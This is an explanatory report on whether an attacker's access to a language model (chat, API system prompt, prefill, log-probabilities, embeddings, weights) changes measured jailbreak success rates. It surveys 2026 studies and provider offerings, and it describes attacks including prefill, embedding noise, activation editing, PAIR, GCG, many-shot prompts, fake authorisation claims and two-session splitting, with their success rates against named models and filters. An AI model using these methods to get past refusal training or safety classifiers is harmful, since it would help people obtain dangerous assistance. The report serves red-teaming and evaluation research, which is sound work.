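# Does the attacker's type of access change how vulnerable a language model measures, and what should follow for release?

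## What kinds of access can an attacker have to a language model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Developers train the model further to turn it into an assistant. This includes refusal training, in which they reward the model for declining requests for help with, for example, malware or a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input or intervention that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse.

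Researchers score jailbreaks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response that a judge, often another language model, counts as harmful. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to judge each reply alongside its request. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) used two models built to detect harmful content and, for its main figures, counted a success only when both judged the response harmful. Whether two rates are comparable depends on the judge and on the attacker's access. Papers report an ASR for a model whether the attacker types into a phone app or has the model's files on a private server.

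Those files hold the model's weights, or parameters, which are the learned numbers (often billions of them) that determine what it outputs. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company that hosts a model can add system-level safeguards, meaning input and output filters, monitoring and account bans, but these are not part of the weights. Struppek and colleagues point out that people who run a model locally can disable external filters, which leaves refusal training as an open-weight model's main safeguard.

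### One request, from text to reply

Suppose a user types a request for a phishing email into a chat app. An input filter, typically a separate classifier, may block the message before the main model runs. If the message passes, the app wraps it in a chat template, a fixed format that uses special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. A copy of DeepSeek's formatting notes on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists markers for the start of the sequence, the user's turn, the assistant's turn, the end of the assistant's turn and the model's reasoning. It also lists six roles that a message can have, including one used only for DeepSeek's internal search agent. A system prompt with standing instructions about the assistant's job and tone usually comes before the user's message.

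The app's user controls only one slot in this format. Customers of an API, the interface through which other software calls the model, typically also write the system prompt and send the earlier turns of the conversation, while the provider still places the markers. This extra control can change an attack's success rate a good deal. Park and colleagues kept an attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, which gave the model one of five personality descriptions unrelated to safety. On Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight model from Meta, one attack's success rate went from 2% to 58%. Plain harmful requests succeeded 0% of the time under all five personalities, so the personalities were not jailbreaks in themselves. They also didn't always help the attacker. On Llama-3.1-8B, a different attack's success rate dropped from 54% to as low as 2%.

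Next, a tokeniser splits the formatted text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The role markers become special tokens. Someone with raw token access controls this sequence and can put any marker anywhere. They can also add text after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. This text is called a prefill, and the model continues it as the start of its own answer.

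Struppek and colleagues give the formula. Normally the model draws each token $y_t$ of its answer from a distribution that depends on the request $x$ and on the answer so far:

$$P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

With a prefill, the attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens as $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and the model's own contribution starts one token later:

$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

The weights and computation are the same, but refusal training often works by making a refusal likely right after a harmful request, and the attacker has already put other text there.

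The model now looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of $d$ numbers, so that $n$ tokens become a $d \times n$ matrix. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) write the whole computation as $\mathcal{M}(\mathcal{E}(\mathcal{T}(x)))$, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the tokeniser, $\mathcal{E}$ the embedding lookup and $\mathcal{M}$ everything after it. Because the vocabulary is finite, text can produce only a limited set of vectors at each position, but an attacker with embedding access is not restricted to that set. In Dubey and colleagues' attack, $\mathcal{M}$ receives $\mathcal{E}(\mathcal{T}(x)) + Z$, where $Z$ is a matrix of random noise, and the attacker draws fresh noise until the model gives a harmful reply.

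The matrix then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer produces internal states, called activations, that feed the next. An attacker who runs the network can record the activations and compute gradients, which show how a small change at any point would alter the output. They can also change the activations or weights rather than the input, which is called model tampering. Dubey and colleagues compare their noise attack with two examples of model tampering. One permanently edits the model by pruning neurons associated with refusal. The other removes a refusal-related direction from the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights.

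The last layer yields logits, one score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the system samples the next token from them. Logit access is sight of these scores or of the logarithms of the probabilities. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide to the feature for the company's Gemini models, describes it as showing the probability of the chosen token and of its top alternatives. To someone who sees only text, a refusal is a refusal. Log-probabilities also reveal whether it was a close call.

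Sampling also has adjustable settings, such as temperature, which changes how often unlikely tokens are chosen. Someone running a model locally can set these freely, but according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, does not allow custom temperature values. Each chosen token is added to the sequence, and the loop repeats until the reply is complete. An output filter may then inspect the reply and withhold it, and monitoring can continue afterwards.

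### Writing, reading and safeguards

Papers usually rank attackers by their level of access, from black-box to white-box. Park and colleagues follow this ranking in choosing their three attacks. The black-box attack refines its prompts with the help of a second language model, the gray-box attack uses log-probabilities, and the white-box attack has access to the model's internals.

The ladder treats access as one quantity, which fits poorly with two attacks in Dubey and colleagues' comparison. I-GCG uses gradients from inside the network to choose a string of extra tokens to append to a request. Anyone could paste the resulting text into a chat box, though it might not work there. The noise attack writes directly into the embedding matrix but requires no gradients, no view of the weights and no knowledge of what the embeddings are. Both attacks count as white-box because researchers run them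 on downloaded models, but a hypothetical hosted service that accepted embeddings as input would be exposed to the noise attack and not to the gradient search.

An attacker's level of access is clearer when split into three parts: what they can write into the model, what they can read from it, and which safeguards stand between them and it. Logit access lets an attacker read more about the model's output but gives no new way to change the input. Prefill is a form of write access, and an attacker who uses it may see only the finished text. Downloading the weights gives every form of read and write access. It also removes the safeguards, including the filters, the monitoring and the account that a provider could ban. If a downloaded model has a higher ASR than a hosted version of the same model, the missing filters could account for the whole gap.

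So the levels have only a partial order. One level is at least as strong as another if it permits all the writing and reading that the other permits and adds no safeguard that the other lacks. Running the weights locally is at least as strong as any other way of using the same model. An API with a system prompt is at least as strong as the chat app, provided the company runs the same safeguards around both. But an API that offers prefill without log-probabilities can't be ranked against one that offers log-probabilities without prefill. Fine-tuning APIs are the hardest to rank, because the customer changes the weights without seeing them. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer then uses that copy on the provider's servers.

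### What providers offer in December 2026

Several of these options have disappeared from leading hosted models. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* used to promote prefill, in which developers control the format of an answer by writing its opening in the assistant's message and letting Claude continue from it. The Claude 4.6 models ended support for prefill on every cloud platform that sells them, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), release notes from the software vendor Agno. For the current models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that a prefill returns an error and tells developers to use the system prompt instead. With Fable 5.2, a request also fails by default if a developer alters earlier turns and then sends back the model's reasoning from the original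 conversation, though the developer can choose to drop that reasoning and continue.

Some other providers still offer prefill. Notes from September 2026 for a software package on pkg.go.dev (2026) describe DeepSeek's version, called prefix completion, as a separate beta protocol. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, documentation for a library that connects software to many providers, lists DeepSeek and Mistral as supporting prefill. It also lists Anthropic without an exception for the newer Claude models, so its Mistral entry is weak evidence of what Mistral offers today.

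Log-probabilities have become scarcer in the same way. According to OpenAI's changelog, GPT-6 Astra does not support them. For the rest of the family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings unless reasoning effort is "none", which means the model answers without a reasoning phase. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* why log-probabilities had stopped working after being available on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The answer was that this was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". DeepSeek still provides them. Its *FIM Completion API (Beta)* documents an endpoint for V4-Pro that takes a bare prompt and returns log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens.

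OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to its deprecations page. Organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers cannot start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires the model they are based on, which may be soon. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* noted that supervised fine-tuning covered only variants of GPT-4.1, and OpenAI shuts down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January.

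Providers now document safeguards as part of their hosted models. Fable 5.2 has safety classifiers, and Anthropic requires 30-day data retention from customers who use it. Developers can have requests that the classifiers decline re-run automatically on an older Claude model, so a tester who turns this on may score the older model's reply instead of Fable 5.2's. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but only organisations that Anthropic has verified can use it. OpenAI blocks some requests and shows developers which of their end users sent them. For GPT-6 Astra, it also checks agent work and can stop a conversation for review.

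When a model's weights are open, whoever hosts it decides what access users get. NVIDIA serves DeepSeek's model to people with a verified account, according to its page for *deepseek-ai/deepseek-v4-pro-0813*. Its sample code for a smaller DeepSeek model lets the caller pass settings to the chat template, for instance to turn reasoning on. Another host could expose more of the token sequence or run stricter filters.

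| Product | What the user can write | What the user can read | What stands in the way | On offer in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Messages | Replies | Provider's filters, monitoring and account bans | Yes: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini |
| API with system prompt | Messages, system prompt, earlier turns | Replies | Provider's safeguards | Yes: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra |
| API with prefill | The same, plus the start of the reply | Replies | Provider's safeguards | DeepSeek, in beta; no longer Claude |
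| API with log-probabilities | Messages or a bare prompt | Replies and the scores of likely tokens | Provider's safeguards | DeepSeek; GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna without reasoning; not GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3 models |
| Fine-tuning API | Training examples, which change the weights | Replies | Provider's safeguards and limits on who qualifies | OpenAI: active existing customers only, until 6 January 2027 |
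| Open weights on a third party's servers | Messages and whatever else the host accepts | Replies and whatever else the host returns | The host's account rules and any filters it runs | Yes: DeepSeek-V4-Pro at NVIDIA |
| Open weights run locally | Everything: tokens, embeddings, activations, weights | Everything, including logits and gradients | Only the model's own refusal training, which the user can alter | Yes: Llama, Qwen3, gpt-oss |

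An attack success rate from an older paper may therefore describe access that the same company no longer sells. Developers of open-weight models cannot withdraw prefill or logits, because people already have the weights. If a company starts with a chat app and publishes the weights a year later, its model moves from the top row of the table to the bottom, and test results from the chat app may not hold for the published weights. Does a model's measured vulnerability depend on the attacker's access? If so, what should a developer do before a release, and what should a regulator require?

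## When are two jailbreak success rates comparable?

The success rates in *Activation Surgery* (Jenny, Dentan and colleagues, 2026) and *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) aren't directly comparable, because the two teams used different models, requests and definitions of success. Jenny and colleagues overwrote the internal activations of Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, and got usable harmful answers to 30% of 520 requests. They generated 32 answers per request, had a language model rank the promising ones and read the top three themselves, counting a request only if one of those three gave actionable help. He and colleagues only sent messages to Meta's older Llama 3.1 8B, and one of their attacks succeeded on 99% of 200 requests. They used a classifier to judge success and allowed up to 100 calls to the model per request. These differences could explain why the attack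 with less access had the higher success rate.

### More access cannot lower the worst case

Take one model, one list of $n$ requests, one definition of a harmful reply and one budget of effort. Let $A_1$ be the set of attacks that someone with access level 1 can carry out within the budget, and $A_2$ the same for level 2. The worst-case vulnerability $V$ is the share of requests for which at least one available attack works:

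$$V_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a \in A_j} s(x_i, a)$$

Here $s(x_i, a)$ is 1 if attack $a$ gets a harmful reply to request $x_i$, and 0 if it doesn't. If everything possible at level 1 is also possible at level 2, then $A_2$ contains $A_1$. For example, someone who has downloaded a model can always type what a chat user could type. The maximum over a larger set can't be smaller, so $V_1 \le V_2$.

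Measuring $V$ directly would require trying every attack. A test tries only some of them, so the measured rate $m$ is a lower bound, with $m_1 \le V_1$ and $m_2 \le V_2$. (This assumes that the judge doesn't count harmless replies as successes and that the sample is large enough for luck not to matter.) These inequalities don't determine which of $m_1$ and $m_2$ is larger. If $m_2$ is lower, the level 2 search missed attacks that the level 1 search found. The model is no safer at level 2, and the higher measured rate is the best lower bound on $V_2$.

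*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares three attacks on the same models, using the same 200 requests, the same judge and a cap of ten steps per request. Two of them need only chat access: a template attack, which wraps the request in stock disguises, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. The third, GCG, is a gradient search like I-GCG, so it needs the weights. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, PAIR succeeded on 98% of requests, the templates on 86% and GCG on 36%. Anyone with the weights can also run PAIR, so 98% is the better lower bound for white-box access. Ten steps is also a short run for GCG, which researchers often run for hundreds.

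The choice of attack can determine whether safety training seems to have worked. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training. GCG's success rate was higher on that version, at 67%, while PAIR's was lower, at 75%. A tester who used only GCG would conclude that the training had backfired. The success rate of the best attack on each version was 98% without the extra training and 83% with it.

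The success rate of one version of an attack can also understate how many requests the attack can succeed on. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran 36 variants of an attack that teaches the model a cipher and then makes the request in it. On Mistral-7B, the best variant succeeded on 81 of 100 requests, but every request succeeded with at least one variant. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 17 and 43. Some of the gain may come from making 36 attempts at each request.

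### Where the levels do not nest

The inequality fails when greater access comes with an extra filter or without the tools that a hosted service adds. A hosted assistant that searches the web and runs code can give help that the weights alone can't, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page the assistant reads. Someone who downloads the weights gets neither the tools nor that way to attack unless they rebuild the system around the model. If the hosted service runs a newer or larger model than the published one, the two types of access aren't nested.

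A tokeniser turns every message into a sequence of tokens, but some sequences cannot come from any message because the tokeniser would merge neighbouring pieces differently. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for robustness research from the Technical University of Munich, checks the whole conversation for these unreachable sequences. Across 3,000 GCG runs, its check caught 2% more of them than existing checks, and the problem affected 94% of the runs. A researcher who searches over tokens on a downloaded model may therefore report an attack as a chat vulnerability when no chat user could send it.

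### One attempt or many

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. The paper likens breaking the first condition to running a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Its analysis covers prompt-based attacks and excludes those that use the weights, but both conditions apply at least as strongly when attackers have different types of access.

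The number of attempts is the commonest way to breach the first condition. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$ = 2%, the chance of at least one success is 2% after one try, about 33% after 20 tries and about 90% after 115. The model is equally robust in all three cases.

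For a list of requests, the formula also assumes that every request has the same $p$. If half the requests have a 4% chance of success per try and the other half can't succeed, the average is still 2%, but 115 tries succeed on just under 50% of requests, and more tries can't raise that above 50%. Using an average $p$ in the formula therefore overstates what repetition achieves. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that success grows only slowly, as a polynomial in the number of samples, when the attacker doesn't inject adversarial text. Independence is also doubtful, because PAIR uses each refusal to write the next prompt, so its later tries may be better than its first.

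Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a published comparison on a Llama 2 model. A new method scored 89% and GCG scored 31%, but the new method drew 392 replies per request and kept the most promising one, while GCG got a single reply. With 392 tries, a request that has a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues also revisited *JailbreakRadar* (2024), which compared 17 jailbreaks and allowed each about 50 tries, but gave the unmodified requests only one. When they sent Llama 2 7B the unmodified requests 50 times each, with highly random sampling, the success rate was 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model. The judges weren't identical, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the jailbreak's apparent strength could have come from repeating the request.

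Rankings of attacks can change just as easily. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 requests. On one of the models, Vicuna-7B, an attack that keeps rephrasing the request scored 64%, while DeepInception, which sets the request in a fictional scene, scored 32%. The rephrasing attack had five parallel searches of up to five rounds each, and DeepInception had one reply. When the researchers cut the rephrasing attack to one search and gave DeepInception five replies, DeepInception scored 66% and the rephrasing attack 16%. They changed both the number of searches and the number of replies, so the reversal can't be attributed to the reply count alone.

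He and colleagues found a cleaner reversal by tracking success call by call. On Llama 3.1 8B, they compared TAP, an attack in which a language model grows and prunes a tree of prompts, with Best-of-N, which resends the request with small random changes. After five calls, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

The right measure of an attacker's effort depends on the type of access. Because providers limit calls and may ban accounts that make suspicious ones, He and colleagues count calls to the target model, including refused and blocked ones. Someone running downloaded weights has no account to lose but needs computing time. Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations. To reach 50% success on one version of Tulu 3, another open-weight model, GCG needed about 521 trillion operations per request, PAIR 80 trillion and the templates 41 trillion.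 *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* likewise found prompt-based attacks more efficient than optimisation. Two attacks that make the same number of calls can therefore need very different amounts of computation. Operations are harder to count for closed models, because outsiders rarely know how much computation those models use.

### The judge

The largest gap in success rates in Nguyen and colleagues' study came from the choice of judge. Their low-resource-language attack translates a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the reply back. They tested it on 150 cases (50 requests on each of three models). A keyword check, which counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0%. A trained classifier gave 62.7%. Qwen3-30B, a language model following written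 criteria on whether an answer is specific and convincing, gave 2.7%. The attack ranked first of eight under the first two judges and last under Qwen3. The researchers read the 50 replies from Vicuna, one of the three models, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

Qwen3 was not always stricter than the classifier. It counted 37.3% of DeepInception's cases as successes, while the classifier counted none. Qwen3 is also not a reference standard, because the researchers didn't check its judgments against independent human labels, and two of the attacks used the same model to write or select their prompts. One of these attacks, which rewords requests persuasively, had the highest success rate under Qwen3, at 52.7%.

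Automated judges can differ widely from human labellers. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested three language models as judges on 596 labelled responses. They caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones, so a researcher could report very different success rates from identical replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels and found that judges performed close to chance. That result covers only replies that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so it describes contested cases and not the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. But success rates are calculated by counting flagged replies, so these errors still affect them. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for replies wrongly flagged as harmful.

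Chouldechova and colleagues write the effect as a formula. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, the expected measured rate is

$$E[m] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose two models are equally vulnerable, with a true jailbreak success rate $\alpha$ of 50%. On the first model, the judge flags 90% of successful attempts and 30% of failed ones, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, it flags 76% of successful attempts and 16% of failed ones, so the measured rate is 46%. The measured rates differ even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both models.

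Using the same judge at every access level is therefore not enough, because its error rates can change with the kind of output an attack produces. Jenny and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was good at recognising refusals after their activation edits but often rated vague answers as actionable, so they read the finalists themselves. False alarms also invalidate the lower-bound argument, since they can push $m$ above $V$.

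Repeating a request gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would record at least one success for about 39.5% of requests over 50 independent tries, even if the model never helped. They also sent Llama 2-7B each of their 50 requests 100 times, unchanged, at the default randomness setting of Ollama, a program for running models locally. With one try per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges. With 100 tries, it was 100% under the keyword judge, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3. An informal reading by the researchers gave about 42%.

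So part of the rise is real. If the 50% figure is right and $p$ is the same for every request, then $p$ is about 0.7%, and a test that tries each of 50 requests once would find no successes about 71% of the time.

### Requests, versions, settings and the ceiling

A high success rate may also mean that the requests weren't harmful. Among the 160 requests in *JailbreakRadar*, Chouldechova and colleagues found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly would. Answering such requests raises the success rate at every level of access without showing any weakness in the model.

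Success rates also depend on details of the set-up. *AdversariaLLM* corrected errors in how existing tools formatted and split text, which raised GCG's success rate on some models by up to 28% with the same weights and requests. The version of the model matters as well. He et al. used dated versions of OpenAI's models, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro they tested whatever version the providers were serving at the time, so another team could repeat the test on a different model under the same name.

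Control over sampling settings is part of an attacker's access because the settings can change the success rate, and their effect depends on the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues tried 49 settings on Llama 2 and found that the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The rate for the best of 49 replies rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

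Success rates near 100% hide the effect of an attacker's access. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the template attack, PAIR and GCG all had a 99% success rate. If chat access already gives 99%, further access can add at most one point. The templates still needed less computation than GCG, reaching 50% success after about 8 trillion operations, compared with 20 trillion for GCG.

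### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

No published study appears to measure chat, raw token, logit and embedding access on the same model with the same requests, judge and budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues come closest, but they did not test embedding attacks or attacks that rely on log-probabilities alone. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) compares an embedding attack with three competing attacks, using one pipeline and the same judges, but the comparison is meant to rank attacks, not types of access. Much of the software for a fuller study already exists, since *AdversariaLLM* includes text, token and embedding attacks and records queries, time and computation for each.

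A fair comparison would:

- use the same weights, system prompt and chat template at every level, and test any filters separately, so that their effect doesn't pass for an effect of access;
- use the same requests, all of them clear violations of a stated policy, and publish the result for each one;
- let the attacker at each level also use every attack from the levels it contains, since an embedding attack can score below plain requests that the same attacker could have sent;
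- give the attacker with less access the same total budget, so that extra tries don't pass for extra access;
- send the unmodified requests as many times as the attack gets, with the same sampling settings;
- report success at several budgets, in both calls and computation;
- have one judge score the saved replies from every level, and check that judge against human labels at each level separately;
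- choose requests and budgets hard enough that chat access alone stays well below 100%.

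## How vulnerable do models look through a chat interface or API?

An attacker with chat access can only send text, and normally judges whether an attack worked by reading the reply. The simplest text-only attacks are written by hand and present a harmful request as fiction, a translation exercise or the work of an authorised expert. Refusal training uses a finite set of examples, so a model may not refuse a harmful request in an unfamiliar form. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) gathered 67 building blocks for such attacks, largely from published research, code repositories and online forums, and counted more than 100 million valid combinations.

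Other attacks automate the search for wording, either by rewriting the request (PAIR and TAP) or by resending it many times (Best-of-N). Over many turns, an attacker can start with innocuous questions and build on each answer to ask for more. Many-shot jailbreaking fills one long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, so that another harmful answer fits the pattern.

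Some attacks work without the model's reply. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built an automated attack whose only feedback is whether a filter blocked each message. The attack succeeded against Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. Human testers had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking these filters, with one full success.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro at three levels of access

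In May 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, published *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), which tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro under different types of attacker access. The model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers then tried three attacks, all through DeepSeek's official API.

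| What the attacker wrote | Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | A public jailbreak, reused without changes | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| User's message and system message | A false claim of special authorisation | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| Both messages and a prefill | A fake safety check at the start of the reply | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

The weakest form of access already gave full success, so these numbers can't show whether extra access helps an attacker. The slightly lower rates for the other two forms don't mean that extra access hinders an attacker, since anyone who can write a prefill can also send the public jailbreak.

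The times are just as hard to compare. The 15 minutes include the time spent reusing a prompt that someone had written for an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and posted on social media, but not the time spent developing it. If DeepSeek trained the tested model to resist that prompt, an attacker limited to the user's message would have to find a new one, and repeating the test might then show a difference between the access levels.

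The test showed that the jailbreaks produced useful answers. Some jailbreaks damage a model's reasoning, but Struppek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken. They attribute the model's initial refusals to its training, but they used the official API, so a filter could have produced some of those refusals. If DeepSeek was running filters, the attacks bypassed them too.

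### A different attack gives a different score

DeepSeek-V4-Pro can also look like one of the safest models available. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested four models on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, where lower scores mean greater robustness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best score (0.032) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the worst (0.203).

He and Li (2026), in *For Research Purpose Only*, found a similar spread within one study. They tested three commercial and two open-weight models with existing attacks and a new one they developed, which splits the work of answering a request between two separate sessions. The target model does either both parts or only the second, after GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, has done the first. All the attacks need only black-box access, though the two-session attack also uses the API's function-calling feature where a model supports it.

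| Attack | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 15% | 13.5% | 17% | 6% | 22% |
| Many-shot | 0% | 44% | 68.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Two sessions, target only | 34.5% | 33% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| Two sessions, GPT-4o first | 79.5% | 83.5% | 79% | 87.5% | 76.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most vulnerable of the five models to many-shot jailbreaking and the least vulnerable to the two-session attack without GPT-4o, so a ranking based on either attack alone would be nearly meaningless. Testing DeepSeek-V4-Pro with only the two older attacks would have produced a success rate of at most 6%. FAR.AI's 100% figure may apply to a different version of the model, since He and Li cite DeepSeek's August release.

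The percentages are averages over two sets of requests with different judges, which hides some large disagreements. PAIR's 22% on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, combines 41% on one set with 0% and 6% from two judges on the other. PAIR was also limited to three searches of up to five rounds each, less than it normally gets. He and Li report that their attack still outperformed PAIR under its normal limit. Their attack also used fewer tokens, roughly 10,000 to 13,000 per request when it used GPT-4o, compared with about 37,000 to 69,000 for PAIR on these five models.

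The strongest attack averaged 80.7% on the commercial models and 82.0% on the open-weight ones. Companies that keep their weights private can run filters, which could widen the gap. It may be small here because the benchmark requests cover a wide range of misuse, including harassment and copyright violation, and providers may not aim their strongest filters at those.

### What the safeguards around a model add

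UK AISI's tests suggest that how vulnerable a model looks depends heavily on the subject of the request. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported how long the institute's team needed to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works across many harmful requests. On one model, it took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Davies attributed the difference to companies' investment in separate classifiers and additional training to guard against a small subset of requests.

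Investment in safeguards can quickly make models harder to break. UK AISI's testers broke one model in about ten minutes but needed more than seven hours to break another released six months later. UK AISI describes this as a 40-fold increase in the time needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse. Part of the increase arose because the testers broke the first model with an attack that was already public. They still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

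FAR.AI estimated the effort in dollars for models released in 2026. Timm and colleagues tested four companies' flagship models through their APIs in June and July, with the companies' safeguards in place. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from their building blocks, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) assembled another 500. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cybersecurity.

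Among the random attacks, 63 (6.3%) were universal on Grok 4.5 and 18 (1.8%) on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and finding one cost an average of about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. Among the expert's 500 attacks, 385 (77%) were universal on Grok and 231 (46%) on Gemini. Access was the same for both sets of attacks, so an attacker's skill can matter more than the features of the API.

The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. The estimate must be a lower bound, because zero successes in 1,000 random attacks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, or one attack in 260.

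The judge's errors made the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak harder to reach. Compared with human labels, the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed jailbreaks but missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76% and barely count as universal. In biology, the judge missed 33% of successful jailbreaks, so the same attack would score about 67% and not count. The misses probably cluster among borderline replies, since Timm and colleagues did find universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Even so, their counts of universal jailbreaks are more likely too low than too high.

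They also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because running those at scale was too expensive. This may explain why other testers found universal jailbreaks where the leaderboard tests found none. A determined expert may still be able to break a system that is much harder to break than its competitors. FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, but UK AISI's experts found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, including in multi-turn tasks where the model acts as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

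OpenAI's figures often describe the model without its filters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that its jailbreak tests target the main model directly and measure only one layer of protection. One test uses fixed prompts. Another uses attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, and counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$ attempts allowed.

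OpenAI reports that, in its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This comparison may overstate Astra's advantage, because OpenAI had attacker models write the system card's fixed prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models, and it warns that lower scores for those models are to be expected. If the 59% comes from the same prompts, it understates how often GPT-5.6 Sol would refuse attacks that weren't tailored to its family.

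In OpenAI's test, Sol had a 41% failure rate without filters, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks with them. The filters probably account for some of the difference, but these results don't show how much. The two tests used different prompts, and OpenAI counted single failures while FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on most requests in an area. Measuring the filters' contribution would require running the same attacks with the filters on and off.

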